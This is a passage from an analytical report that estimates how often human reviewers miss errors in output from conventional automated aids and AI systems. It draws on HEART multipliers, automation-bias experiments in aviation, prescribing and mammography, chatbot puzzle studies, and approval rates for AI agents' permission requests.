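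If a model gets 50 drafts in 1,000 wrong, the checking condition implies that a good reviewer would miss about 17 of the 50. The analyst should divide the 50 by 3, not multiply it by 3 for lack of checking, because the model's measured error rate already describes unchecked output.

With human work, an analyst can mistakenly credit the same check twice. HEART's nominal HEPs assume that independent checking is in place, and Chandler and colleagues note that the task definitions already include the effects of recovery, meaning the correction of errors before they do harm. Suppose a hospital compares AI drafts with replies that clinicians write themselves and colleagues check. If the analyst gives the writing an HEP of 0.02 and multiplies it by 0.16 for the colleague's check, the result is 0.0032. A more consistent calculation would first remove the assumed checking, which raises the HEP to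 0.06, and then multiply by 0.16 to get about 0.01. The first calculation therefore understates the failure probability of the human process by a factor of three.

The condition also refers to independent checking, and many reviews of AI output are hardly independent. As a remedy, Chandler and colleagues list a check by people or systems with no vested interest in whether the worker succeeds. A clinician who has to write a new reply whenever a draft is wrong has some interest in judging the draft correct. Watson and Sides recommend doing an independent check at a different time and place from the original work, and using different sources of information. A reviewer who compares a draft with the same model's summary of the patient's record does not meet that standard.

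A separate condition, the lack of varied information for checking accuracy, has a maximum multiplier of 2.5. It can apply directly to the reviewer. If the reviewer sees only the draft, the full multiplier would raise the complex-task HEP from 0.16 to 0.4.

HEART has no model of dependence, so it provides no way to adjust for a second reviewer. Multiplying 0.16 by 0.16 gives a joint miss rate of about 0.026, but this assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. With THERP's value of 0.5 for a second checker, the joint rate is 0.08, about three times as high. Chandler and colleagues suggest that analysts using NARA can borrow THERP's treatment of dependence, and doing so is also sensible with HEART.

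### The 2016–2017 revision of the conditions

By the time of the chapter in Boring's volume, Bell and Williams had screened about 35,000 papers, after adding two more psychology journals and about 3,000 more papers from other sources. The number with usable evidence about the error-producing conditions stayed at 180. To qualify, a study needed at least ten participants in each experimental condition, a sample that resembled the working population, and results measured as errors rather than reaction times.

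The table shows the multipliers they changed or added.

| Condition | Original multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Inconsistent displays or procedures | 1.2 | 3 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep |
| More team members than the task needs | 1.03 per extra person | 1.2 per extra person |
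| Age, for recall, recognition and detection tasks | 1.02 | 1.16 for every 10 years from 25 to 85 |
| Distraction or interruption | none | 4 |
| Time of day | none | 2.4 |

Distraction is probably the most important addition for reviewers, because many of them check AI drafts between other jobs. At full effect, it would raise the complex-task HEP from 0.16 to 0.64. The time-of-day multiplier matters mainly for night shifts, because it compares the least reliable hour, around 3 a.m., with the most reliable, around 4 p.m.

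The increase for surplus team members is relevant to the common proposal to add more reviewers, but the evidence for the increase is weak. The original multiplier came from two studies, and Bell and Williams found only one more, in which people were 1.29 times as likely to fail a driving test when another candidate was present. Taking a driving test in front of another candidate is quite different from reviewing a document after a colleague.

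The multiplier of 3 for inadequate checking is among the 32 that stayed the same. Some of these were kept because new studies supported them, and others because Bell and Williams found nothing to challenge them. An unchanged multiplier has therefore not necessarily been tested recently.

### Reliance on automation

Neither the original 38 conditions nor those that Bell and Williams changed or added cover reliance on automation. The nearest in name is unreliable instruments, with a multiplier of 1.5 or 1.6 depending on the published list. Chandler and colleagues write that people who notice an instrument is unreliable stop trusting it, ignore valid readings and prefer their own interpretation even when the evidence against it is overwhelming.

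HEART's adjustment for unreliable instruments can move an estimated miss rate in the wrong direction, because automation bias involves too much trust rather than too little. For a model that is usually right, an analyst would set the proportion for this condition close to 0, and the HEP would hardly change. For a model with frequent and obvious errors, the analyst would raise the reviewer's HEP, yet reviewers who distrust a model are more likely to catch its wrong outputs, even if they also reject some good ones.

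HEART has a condition for monotonous work, which could apply because a reviewer of a good model rarely finds anything wrong. The condition's multiplier is 1.1 for the first half-hour and 1.05 for each hour after that. If these factors compound, four and a half hours of monotonous reviewing would raise the HEP by only about a third. The factory-inspection studies behind THERP suggest reviewers' miss rates increase by more than this when defects are rare.

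The closest condition HEART has to overreliance is misperception of risk, which has a multiplier of 4. An analyst could apply it to a reviewer who believes the AI's output is safer than it is. Williams did not derive the multiplier for automated advice, so the analyst would need experiments on people using automated aids to find out whether 4 is large enough.

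## Extracting miss rates from experiments with conventional automated aids

To test whether HEART's multiplier of 4 is large enough, an analyst needs counts of how people responded when an automated aid misled them. Papers on automation bias contain these counts, but their abstracts often give other statistics, such as the difference between two groups or the share of participants who made at least one error.

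To get a miss rate, the analyst takes only the trials on which the aid was wrong or silent and divides the reviewers' failures by their opportunities to fail. Some papers also report the miss rate for people without the aid on the same events. This unaided rate shows how many of the misses would probably have happened without the aid, but it is not part of the calculation.

Trials in which the aid failed to flag a problem and trials in which it gave wrong advice need separate miss rates. A clinician reading an AI draft that contains an error is most like someone who receives wrong advice, because the error is on the screen. But some AI tools list problems, such as risky clauses in a contract. When such a tool leaves a problem off its list, the rate for unflagged problems is the better guide.

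### A worked example from a simulated flight

The experiment in which students followed about 65 percent of an aid's wrong instructions covers both kinds of failure and has an unaided group. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in the report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid, unlike the map and gauges, could fail.

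Each student flew eight trials of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in total. The aid handled 88 events correctly, gave no message for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. Each aided student therefore had six opportunities to make an omission error and six to make a commission error.

| Event | Average failures per student | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aid silent, students with the aid | 2.44 of 6 | 41% |
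| Same events, students without the aid | 0.18 of 6 | 3% |
| Aid wrong, students with the aid | 3.92 of 6 | 65% |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), a trade-press account of the published paper, gives the same three percentages. One sentence in the NASA report conflicts with them by putting the aided students' accuracy on the silent events at 65 percent, which would mean they missed 35 percent.

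The totals show that the 41 percent figure is right. The aided students responded correctly to an average of 83.03 of the 88 ordinary events. If they also caught 3.56 of the six silent events and resisted 2.08 of the six wrong instructions, their total is 88.67, the overall score in the report. The 65 percent accuracy figure is probably a slip.

An analyst can also recover the actual number of commission errors. The report gives the percentage of students who followed each possible number of wrong instructions, and the percentages match these counts for 39 of the 40 aided students:

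| Wrong instructions followed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

Together they followed 153 of 234 wrong instructions, or 65.4 percent. The same count can't be reconstructed for the silent events, because the statistical test for them appears to cover only 64 of the 80 students. The analyst has to use the average of 2.44 instead.

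Some students were much more inclined than others to follow the aid, so the 234 opportunities are not independent trials. Treating them as independent would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 59 to 71 percent. Allowing for the differences between students widens it to about 56 to 75 percent.

The unaided rate of 3 percent is a poor estimate of how often unaided people get such a task wrong. On the silent events, Skitka counted any button press as noticing the event, even if the student pressed the wrong button. Ordinary events required the correct response, and the unaided students failed on 18 percent of them. The lenient scoring may explain much of the difference between 3 and 18 percent. The comparison between 41 and 3 percent is still fair, because the same scoring applied to both groups.

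There is no unaided rate for the wrong instructions, since a student without an aid has no instruction to follow.

The aid still improved the students' overall performance. They averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with it and 83.68 without it. But a student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so the aided students' own judgement added, on net, less than one correct response. They responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but got about five of the other 88 wrong.

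These results make it harder to justify representing automation bias with HEART's condition for misperception of risk, because the students did not overrate the aid. On average, they estimated that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct, when 94 percent were, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who estimated a higher share of wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. This is only weak evidence that distrust protects people, because catching more wrong instructions may itself have raised a student's estimate.

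### The share of people who err

In the same experiment, 38 of the 39 students followed at least one wrong instruction. A paper could accurately report that 97 percent of participants made commission errors, which a reader might mistake for the miss rate. The share of people who err at least once rises with the number of opportunities, even if the probability of error on each one stays the same.

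The opposite mistake is possible with the experiment on two-person crews that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. It used the same flight task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Counting each solo student as a crew, there were 96 crews, and each faced six silent events and six wrong instructions. Although 51 percent of crews made at least one omission error, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the 6 silent events, or 31 percent. They followed an average of 3.25 of the 6 wrong instructions, or 54 percent (312 of 576). The experiment had no unaided group.

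In the pairs, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. Skitka and colleagues found that pairs and solo students were equally likely to make both kinds of error. If the second student had caught half of what the first missed, as THERP's value of 0.5 for a second checker implies, the pairs would have followed half as many wrong instructions as the solo students did. With 48 crews in each group, a difference that large would almost certainly have been detected, although a reduction of 10 or 15 percent could have gone undetected. The multiplication problems may have made the second student less useful than a dedicated checker.

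The crews' instructions made more difference than their size:

| Instructions before the flight | Wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|
| Crews could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 of 6 (64%) |
| Crews must check it | 3.31 of 6 (55%) |
| Crews must check it, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 of 6 (43%) |

The crews with the usual instructions had almost the same rate as the students in the 1999 experiment, so the 65 percent is not a chance result from one sample. Explaining automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every message from the aid had no effect on either type of error.

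When each participant receives only one wrong output, the miss rate is the share of participants who err. The best-known result with professionals comes from such an experiment, in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation bias*, 1998) tested airline pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays. During a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the alerting system announced an engine fire that had not happened. The pilots had five other indicators of a fire, and the experimenters had reminded them of this beforehand.

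Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right procedure but didn't follow it, so expertise does not always prevent commission errors.

"Virtually all" is an imprecise miss rate, though, and it comes from a single dramatic event. A pilot may act on a doubtful fire warning because waiting seems more dangerous, whereas a clinician can usually take another minute over a doubtful draft. The experiment also had no unaided group. The closest substitute is a different study mentioned in Aviation Today, in which 75 percent of crews with an automatically sensing checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of crews with paper checklists.

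Secondary accounts of this research disagree. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives an omission rate of 55 percent and a commission rate of zero for a 1997 aviation paper by Mosier and others. If that paper describes the same flights, the zero is hard to reconcile with the engine shutdowns. An analyst should check the original counts before using either figure.

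Two experiments from 2008 at the Berlin Institute of Technology show how much the miss rate can vary even when the task hardly changes. Participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an aid displayed a diagnosis and suggested what to do. Participants could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, each of which took a mouse click and stayed visible for ten seconds.

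*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments, in which 21 percent and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Each experiment had 24 participants, so the percentages correspond to 5 and 18 people. The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 9 to 40 percent and 55 to 88 percent, but they do not overlap.

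Training may explain part of the difference. The experiment with the lower rate tested whether exposing people to the aid's rare failures during training helps. In the experiment with the higher rate, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some participants to faults that the aid failed to report. These participants later made fewer omission errors, but accepted wrong diagnoses as often as participants who had only heard that the aid might fail. Experience with missed faults apparently did not make them more careful about wrong diagnoses.

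Manzey and colleagues add that most people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed, and that only a minority of those who did open them made the error. Some people therefore looked at the evidence against the aid and still followed it. An organisation could learn something useful by logging whether its reviewers open the source documents, but it couldn't treat every opened document as a successful check.

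### When people miss many errors without an aid

In the flight experiment, students without an aid noticed nearly all the events that the aid failed to announce. Prescribing errors are much harder to spot. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (David Lyell and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees. For each of nine patient scenarios, the students entered prescriptions from a list of medicines. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient, and the students were supposed to leave it out.

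Three scenarios had no decision support. In another three, the software gave a correct alert for the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three, it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. A standard drug reference was always available on screen, and the students knew they should check the alerts against it.

| Decision support | Dangerous medicine prescribed | Safe medicine left out |
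|---|---|---|
| None | 159 of 324 (49%) | 24 of 324 (7%) |
| Correct | 28 of 338 (8%) | 18 of 338 (5%) |
| Wrong | 277 of 356 (78%) | 229 of 356 (64%) |

The denominators are slightly below 360 because Lyell and colleagues excluded scenarios in which a planned interruption did not occur. Neither interruptions nor longer, more complex scenarios changed the rate of automation-bias errors.

The paper's text says that students missed 28.7 percent more errors with wrong support than with none. This is a difference in percentage points, because they missed 77.8 percent of errors with wrong support and 49.1 percent with none. The miss rate with wrong support is therefore 0.78, not 0.29 or the relative increase of 59 percent.

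Whether to use the miss rate or the difference depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know how many dangerous prescriptions students miss needs the miss rate of 78 percent, because the patient is harmed whether or not the software caused the oversight. The difference of 29 points estimates how much the software added to that rate. For safe medicines, the false alert accounts for almost all of the error rate, since students without support left out only 7 percent of them.

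An aid can reduce misses overall even if its users miss many of its errors. When the alerts were correct, the students missed only 8 percent of the dangerous medicines. At these rates, the software would have to fail on about 59 percent of them before its users missed as many as students without support. This assumes that the miss rates don't change with the software's reliability, which is doubtful. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people are more likely to miss automation's errors when it is highly accurate. In their own experiment, the alerts were wrong in half of the supported scenarios, so users of more reliable software might miss more than 78 percent of its failures.

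The design may also have raised the omission rate. Every scenario with wrong support contained a false alert as well as a missing one. A student who removed the medicine named in the false alert may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. The 78 percent figure therefore applies better to software that points to the wrong problem than to software that gives no warning. The students were also inexperienced prescribers, and their mistakes had no consequences, so the rates for practising doctors could be quite different.

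### Why a pooled risk ratio is not a miss rate

Goddard's thesis contains a systematic review, also published with two colleagues in 2012, that pooled four healthcare studies and found a risk ratio of 1.26 (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Three of the studies tested how doctors read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with and without a wrong computer interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in giving drugs, using either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

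The risk ratio is the error rate with the computer's output divided by the error rate without it. A value of 1.26 means that wrong decisions were 26 percent more common with the computer. It would be the same if the rate rose from 1 to 1.26 percent or from 50 to 63 percent, so it can't tell an analyst how many wrong outputs get past a reviewer. Someone who read "26 percent" as the miss rate would be badly wrong, as the counts behind the ratio show:

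| Study | Errors with the computer's output | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hillson, electrocardiograms | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Southern, electrocardiograms | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| Tsai, electrocardiograms | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Sowan, drug infusions | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Total | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

Even the 54 percent is only a rough average over different tasks. The risk ratio is small partly because the unaided groups were often wrong. When 70 percent of people already make an error, the rate can rise by a factor of at most 1.43. In the flight experiment, the ratio of omission rates is more than 13, largely because the unaided students missed so little.

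An analyst could also take the wrong numbers from the thesis's description of Southern's study. In that study, 17 of 56 doctors who saw the wrong computer interpretation recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 5 of 49 who did not see it. The thesis gives these results, but an earlier sentence reads as if doctors made 56 errors with the interpretation and 49 without it. The counts in the pooled analysis are the ones to use.

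Goddard also reports "negative consultations", in which a person has the right answer and changes it to a wrong one after using the aid. Four studies found these in 6 to 11 percent of cases, including one that found them in 21 of 272. Such a change is strong evidence that the aid caused the error, because the person had already answered correctly. But this figure is lower than the miss rate, because the denominator includes cases in which the advice was right and the numerator leaves out cases in which the person was wrong both before and after using the aid.

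### The rates before 2020

The table puts the rates from the individual experiments together. A dash means that there is no usable figure.

| Experiment | Participants | Failures when the aid was silent | Failures when the aid was wrong | Unaided rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight, 1999, from Skitka | 80 students | 2.44 of 6 per person (41%) | 153 of 234 (65%) | 3% for silent events |
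| False fire message, 1998, from Mosier and colleagues | Airline pilots | – | Virtually all, one event each | – |
| One- and two-person crews, 2000, from Skitka and colleagues | 144 students in 96 crews | About 178 of 576 (31%) | 312 of 576 (54%) | – |
| Fault diagnosis, 2008, from Manzey and colleagues | 24 people | – | 5 of 24 (21%) | – |
| Fault diagnosis, 2008, from Bahner and colleagues | 24 people | – | 18 of 24 (75%) | – |
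| Prescribing, 2017, from *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* | 120 medical students | 277 of 356 (78%) | 229 of 356 (64%) | 49% for missed errors, 7% for false alerts |

An analyst could reasonably take 0.6 as a starting figure for the rate at which people miss wrong advice from a conventional aid, with a range of 0.2 to nearly 1. The rate was between 54 and 65 percent in the flight and prescribing experiments, which have by far the most opportunities for a miss. But 0.6 won't fit every task. In the fault-diagnosis experiment, where checking took only a few clicks, five of 24 people missed the wrong advice.

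Most participants were students, and several tasks required them to divide their attention. Both factors probably make the miss rates higher than those of an experienced reviewer with one document and enough time. However, the participants could usually check a reliable source, such as a gauge or a drug reference, which many reviewers of AI output lack.

These experiments are also a historical baseline, because the aids gave short alerts, instructions or diagnoses, not pages of fluent text. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that radiologists made similar mistakes when they received wrong suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, but miss rates for AI output have to come from studies of that output.

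## Extracting miss rates from studies of people reviewing AI output

An analyst can extract miss rates for AI output the same way as for the older aids. Nearly all the usable rates come from experiments in which researchers chose or created the errors.

### Radiologists who received wrong grades

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

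| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong | Failure rate on wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

The last column is an upper limit on the miss rate because a radiologist could reject the suggested grade and then choose another wrong one, which the scale allows. Even when the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave a different grade to nearly a fifth of the images. The experiment also had no unaided readings, so we can't tell how many of the 12 images they would have graded wrongly on their own.

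Experience helped, but not enough to make the check reliable. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, and still gave the wrong grade more than half the time.

*Augmentation or erosion* cautions against applying these figures to routine screening because the AI was simulated, its 30 percent error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for patients. The high error rate could have made the radiologists more suspicious of the AI than they would be of a more accurate system, so it did not necessarily inflate the failure rates.

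The same review describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing the AI with a human colleague who makes the same mistakes might therefore do little to reduce the reviewer's miss rate.

### People who asked a chatbot for help

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school tested people on seven short puzzles. Each has a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes a little thought. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

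Participants could consult or ignore ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which was available beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access opened it on 52.8 percent of the puzzles it would answer incorrectly. When they did, they followed the wrong answer 79.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 75.9 to 83.4). Judging from the sample size, that rate is based on about 440 openings.

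Multiplying the two percentages gives 42 percent, the share of all available wrong answers that participants followed. This is not a miss rate, because a participant who never opened the chatbot had no output to review. A clinician with an AI draft on the screen always has output to review, so 79.8 percent is the closer match. It may be somewhat high for people who must read every output, since participants who trusted AI more opened the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

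People without a chatbot got 54.2 percent of the puzzles wrong, compared with 68.5 percent for people who had a faulty chatbot available. If the chatbot made no difference when people left it closed, the entire 14.3-point gap came from the 52.8 percent of cases in which they opened it. In those cases, the faulty answers would have raised the error rate by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

Many participants would therefore have made the chatbot's errors on their own. A reviewer would probably reject a strange-looking error far more often. Puzzles designed to mislead people are not a fair sample of office work, though the findings may well have significant implications for managers, as Wharton Executive Education (2026) says.

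Shaw and Nave also tested whether people check more carefully when they receive pay and feedback. In their third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. These participants followed 57.7 percent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 80.0 percent among participants without pay or feedback.

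Pay and feedback cut the share of wrong chatbot answers that people followed by about 22 percentage points, but much of that drop may come from better puzzle-solving rather than better resistance to the AI. On a puzzle without the chatbot, pay and feedback cut the error rate by the same amount, from 57.6 to 35.8 percent. The feedback was also unusually good, because few reviewers at work find out within seconds whether they were right to approve something.

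The evidence on time pressure is too inconsistent to support a multiplier for hurried reviewers. In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3 percent of the wrong answers, and people without a limit followed 74.6 percent. But when Shaw and Nave pooled all their data and sorted the outcomes differently, the rate under time pressure was about 80 percent, and their statistical model linked time pressure to a higher rate of following.

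The pooled data are more useful for separating the detection of an error from its correction. Participants followed 73.2 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, rejected another 7.1 percent but still answered incorrectly, and answered correctly in the remaining 19.7 percent of cases. About a quarter of rejections therefore led to another wrong answer. The right failure rate is 73.2 percent if a rejected draft goes back for more work, and 80.3 percent if the reviewer's own correction goes straight to the customer or patient.

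An organisation also can't rely on reviewers' own judgement of how well they are doing. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 percent on average, compared with 65.3 percent for people without it. Confidence was not significantly lower among those who happened to receive more wrong answers.

### Cancers that the AI did not flag

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. The product had missed cancer in 14 of the 60 mammograms and wrongly flagged 14 cancer-free ones.

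On the 14 cancers without a flag, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71 percent, or about 10 cancers, in the first round without AI to 39 percent, or between 5 and 6, in the second round with it. The miss rate rose from 29 to 61 percent.

In contrast, readers made fewer errors with AI on the 14 mammograms it wrongly flagged. They correctly cleared 21 percent without AI and 39 percent with it, so their error rate fell from 79 to 61 percent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one case in which six of the ten readers marked a harmless area when working alone and only two did so with AI.

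The readers may have become less willing to call anything suspicious by the second round. They would then miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, whether or not the AI influenced them. The comparison cannot rule this out because every reader worked without AI first.

Eye-tracking gives some reason to think the AI was responsible. On the cancers it had not flagged, readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second, 0.44 compared with 0.47. The change is small, but Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Taib and colleagues as saying that visual search changed only when the AI was wrong. A general change of habit between the rounds would probably have affected how readers searched the other mammograms too.

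The test set also had far more cancers than normal screening, with 40 in 60 mammograms compared with fewer than one in 100 in a real programme. The 61 percent miss rate is a reasonable warning about tools that highlight problems, but it is imprecise because it is based on only ten readers and 14 cancers.

### Notes that the reviewer can check from memory

Human review seems to work much better on clinical notes that software has transcribed from speech. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent after people checked the notes. If both figures are shares of the same notes, about 12 percent of the faulty notes (7.8 ÷ 63.6) still had a significant error afterwards.

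The miss rate per error would be even lower if some notes began with several errors, because a note counts as corrected only when all of them are gone. Clinicians probably catch so many errors because they took part in the conversation and know roughly what the note should contain. Speech recognition errors are probably also easier to notice, since a wrong word tends to make the sentence around it read badly, while a language model can write a false statement in good prose.

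*For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Checking also takes time. In one simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. If an organisation expects a 12 percent failure rate but allows 30 seconds per note, its reviewers don't have time for the check that rate assumes.

### The rates since 2023

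The table compares the rates. The numbers of wrong chatbot answers are estimates based on the sample sizes, the rates of chatbot use and the published standard errors. A dash means there is no usable figure.

| Reviewers and task | Wrong outputs | Accepted or missed | Failures without AI | How the reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists grading mammograms, from Dratsch and colleagues | 12 each | At most 80%, 75% and 55%, by experience | – | By reading the image |
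| 238 people solving puzzles, from Shaw and Nave | About 440 | 80% | 54% | By working out the answer |
| 257 people solving puzzles without a time limit, from Shaw and Nave | About 420 | 75% | 53% | By working out the answer |
| 228 people solving puzzles in 30 seconds each, from Shaw and Nave | About 340 | 72% | 67% | By working out the answer quickly |
| 212 people solving puzzles without pay or feedback, from Shaw and Nave | About 400 | 80% | 58% | By working out the answer |
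| 238 people solving puzzles with pay and feedback, from Shaw and Nave | About 390 | 58% | 36% | By working out the answer |
| 10 screening readers, cancers without a flag, from Taib and colleagues | 14 each | 61% | 29% | By reading the image |
| 10 screening readers, false flags, from Taib and colleagues | 14 each | 61% | 79% | By reading the image |
| People checking transcribed clinical notes, from *For the record* | – | About 12% of faulty notes | – | Probably from memory of the conversation |

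A miss rate of 0.7, with a range of about 0.5 to 0.85, is a fair starting figure for a plausible error that the reviewer can detect only by redoing the reasoning or the reading. This is a little higher than the 0.6 from the older experiments, but the tasks differ too much for us to conclude that people have become less careful or that AI is more persuasive than earlier aids. The transcribed notes suggest that 0.7 is far too high when the reviewer already knows what the output should contain.

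The evidence covers only two kinds of medical work and one kind of puzzle, and none of the rates comes from software development. A developer who reviews AI-written code can often run it to see whether it fails, which a radiologist can't do with a mammogram, but code can pass every test and still have a security flaw. An analyst who assesses code review should look for an experiment that counts how many known defects reviewers approve, and treat 0.7 as a placeholder until they find one.

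### Averages and odds ratios

Many studies of people working with faulty AI do not report results for the wrong outputs alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, is one example, though its design is otherwise well suited to measuring miss rates. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

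The physicians with flawed recommendations named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. The first figure averages three cases with wrong advice and three with sound advice:

average error rate = *w* × error rate on wrong outputs + (1 − *w*) × error rate on right outputs

Here *w*, the share of outputs that are wrong, is 0.5, and the average error rate is 23.9 percent. The equation can't determine the error rates on flawed and sound cases separately. The rate on the flawed cases could be anywhere from zero, if the physicians got 47.8 percent of the sound cases wrong, to 47.8 percent, if they got all the sound cases right.

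If we assume that the physicians with flawed recommendations did as well on their three sound cases as the other group did overall, with 9.5 percent wrong, their error rate on the flawed cases would be 38 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the groups was 18.3 points instead of 14.4, and the same calculation with that figure gives 46 percent.

Both estimates include participants who never saw the advice, so neither is a miss rate. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30 percent made errors on 9.5 percent of cases, the error rate among those who consulted it would be between 51 and 62 percent. This is close to the measured rates in the table, but it depends on several assumptions, and a wrong diagnosis isn't always the one the AI suggested. The researchers could settle the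 matter by publishing the results for the three flawed cases.

The same problem affects another trial, covered by McKnight's Senior Living. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0 percent without AI and 11.3 percentage points lower with a systematically biased model. Because a biased model can still be right about many patients, the drop shows that the model did harm but, without the number of wrong predictions, not how often clinicians accepted its mistakes.

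Odds ratios are also hard to convert into miss rates, because the result depends on the comparison rate. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased response from a language model, with an odds ratio of 45.9. If the comparison rate were 1 percent, this would imply a rate of 32 percent with the biased response. If it were 20 percent, the implied rate would be 92 percent. The odds ratio itself is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 6 to 5,868. Some unchanged answers may also have been correct from the start, and so would not be failures.

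*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that training level had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09). This result fits the advantage of experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, but it doesn't give a miss rate for either group of residents, and the paper calls for larger studies to confirm the effect.

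### Approval rates for AI agents' requests

An AI agent working on someone's computer may ask for permission before it deletes a file, runs a program or sends a message. Its developer can easily count how many requests users approve. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users would approve almost anything, because most requests may deserve approval.

An approval rate alone doesn't determine the miss rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its user approves 950, or 95 percent. The miss rate is zero if the 50 rejected requests include all 10 harmful ones, and 100 percent if they include none.

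An approval rate does set a minimum for the miss rate if harmful requests outnumber rejections. With *A* for the approval rate and *e* for the share of requests that are harmful:

miss rate ≥ 1 − (1 − *A*) ÷ *e*

If 100 of the 1,000 requests were harmful and the user rejected only 50 requests in total, at least 50 harmful ones got through, so the miss rate was at least 50 percent. When there are fewer harmful requests than rejections, as there usually will be with a good agent, the formula gives zero or less and so puts no useful lower limit on the user's miss rate.

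An approval rate that rises over time could mean that the agent has improved, that users have stopped reading its requests, or that they have learned to give it tasks it handles well. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to judge independently which requests were harmful, or insert known errors.

The denominator of a utilisation rate can be unclear. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered. If the utilisation rate of 19.4 percent refers to all drafts, staff used the draft for nearly every reply they sent. If it refers only to answered messages, they used it for about one reply in five. Utilisation also rose from 12 to 20 percent after the organisation refined the model's instructions. This could be because the drafts improved, even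 if staff read them as carefully as before.

### Better results despite missed errors

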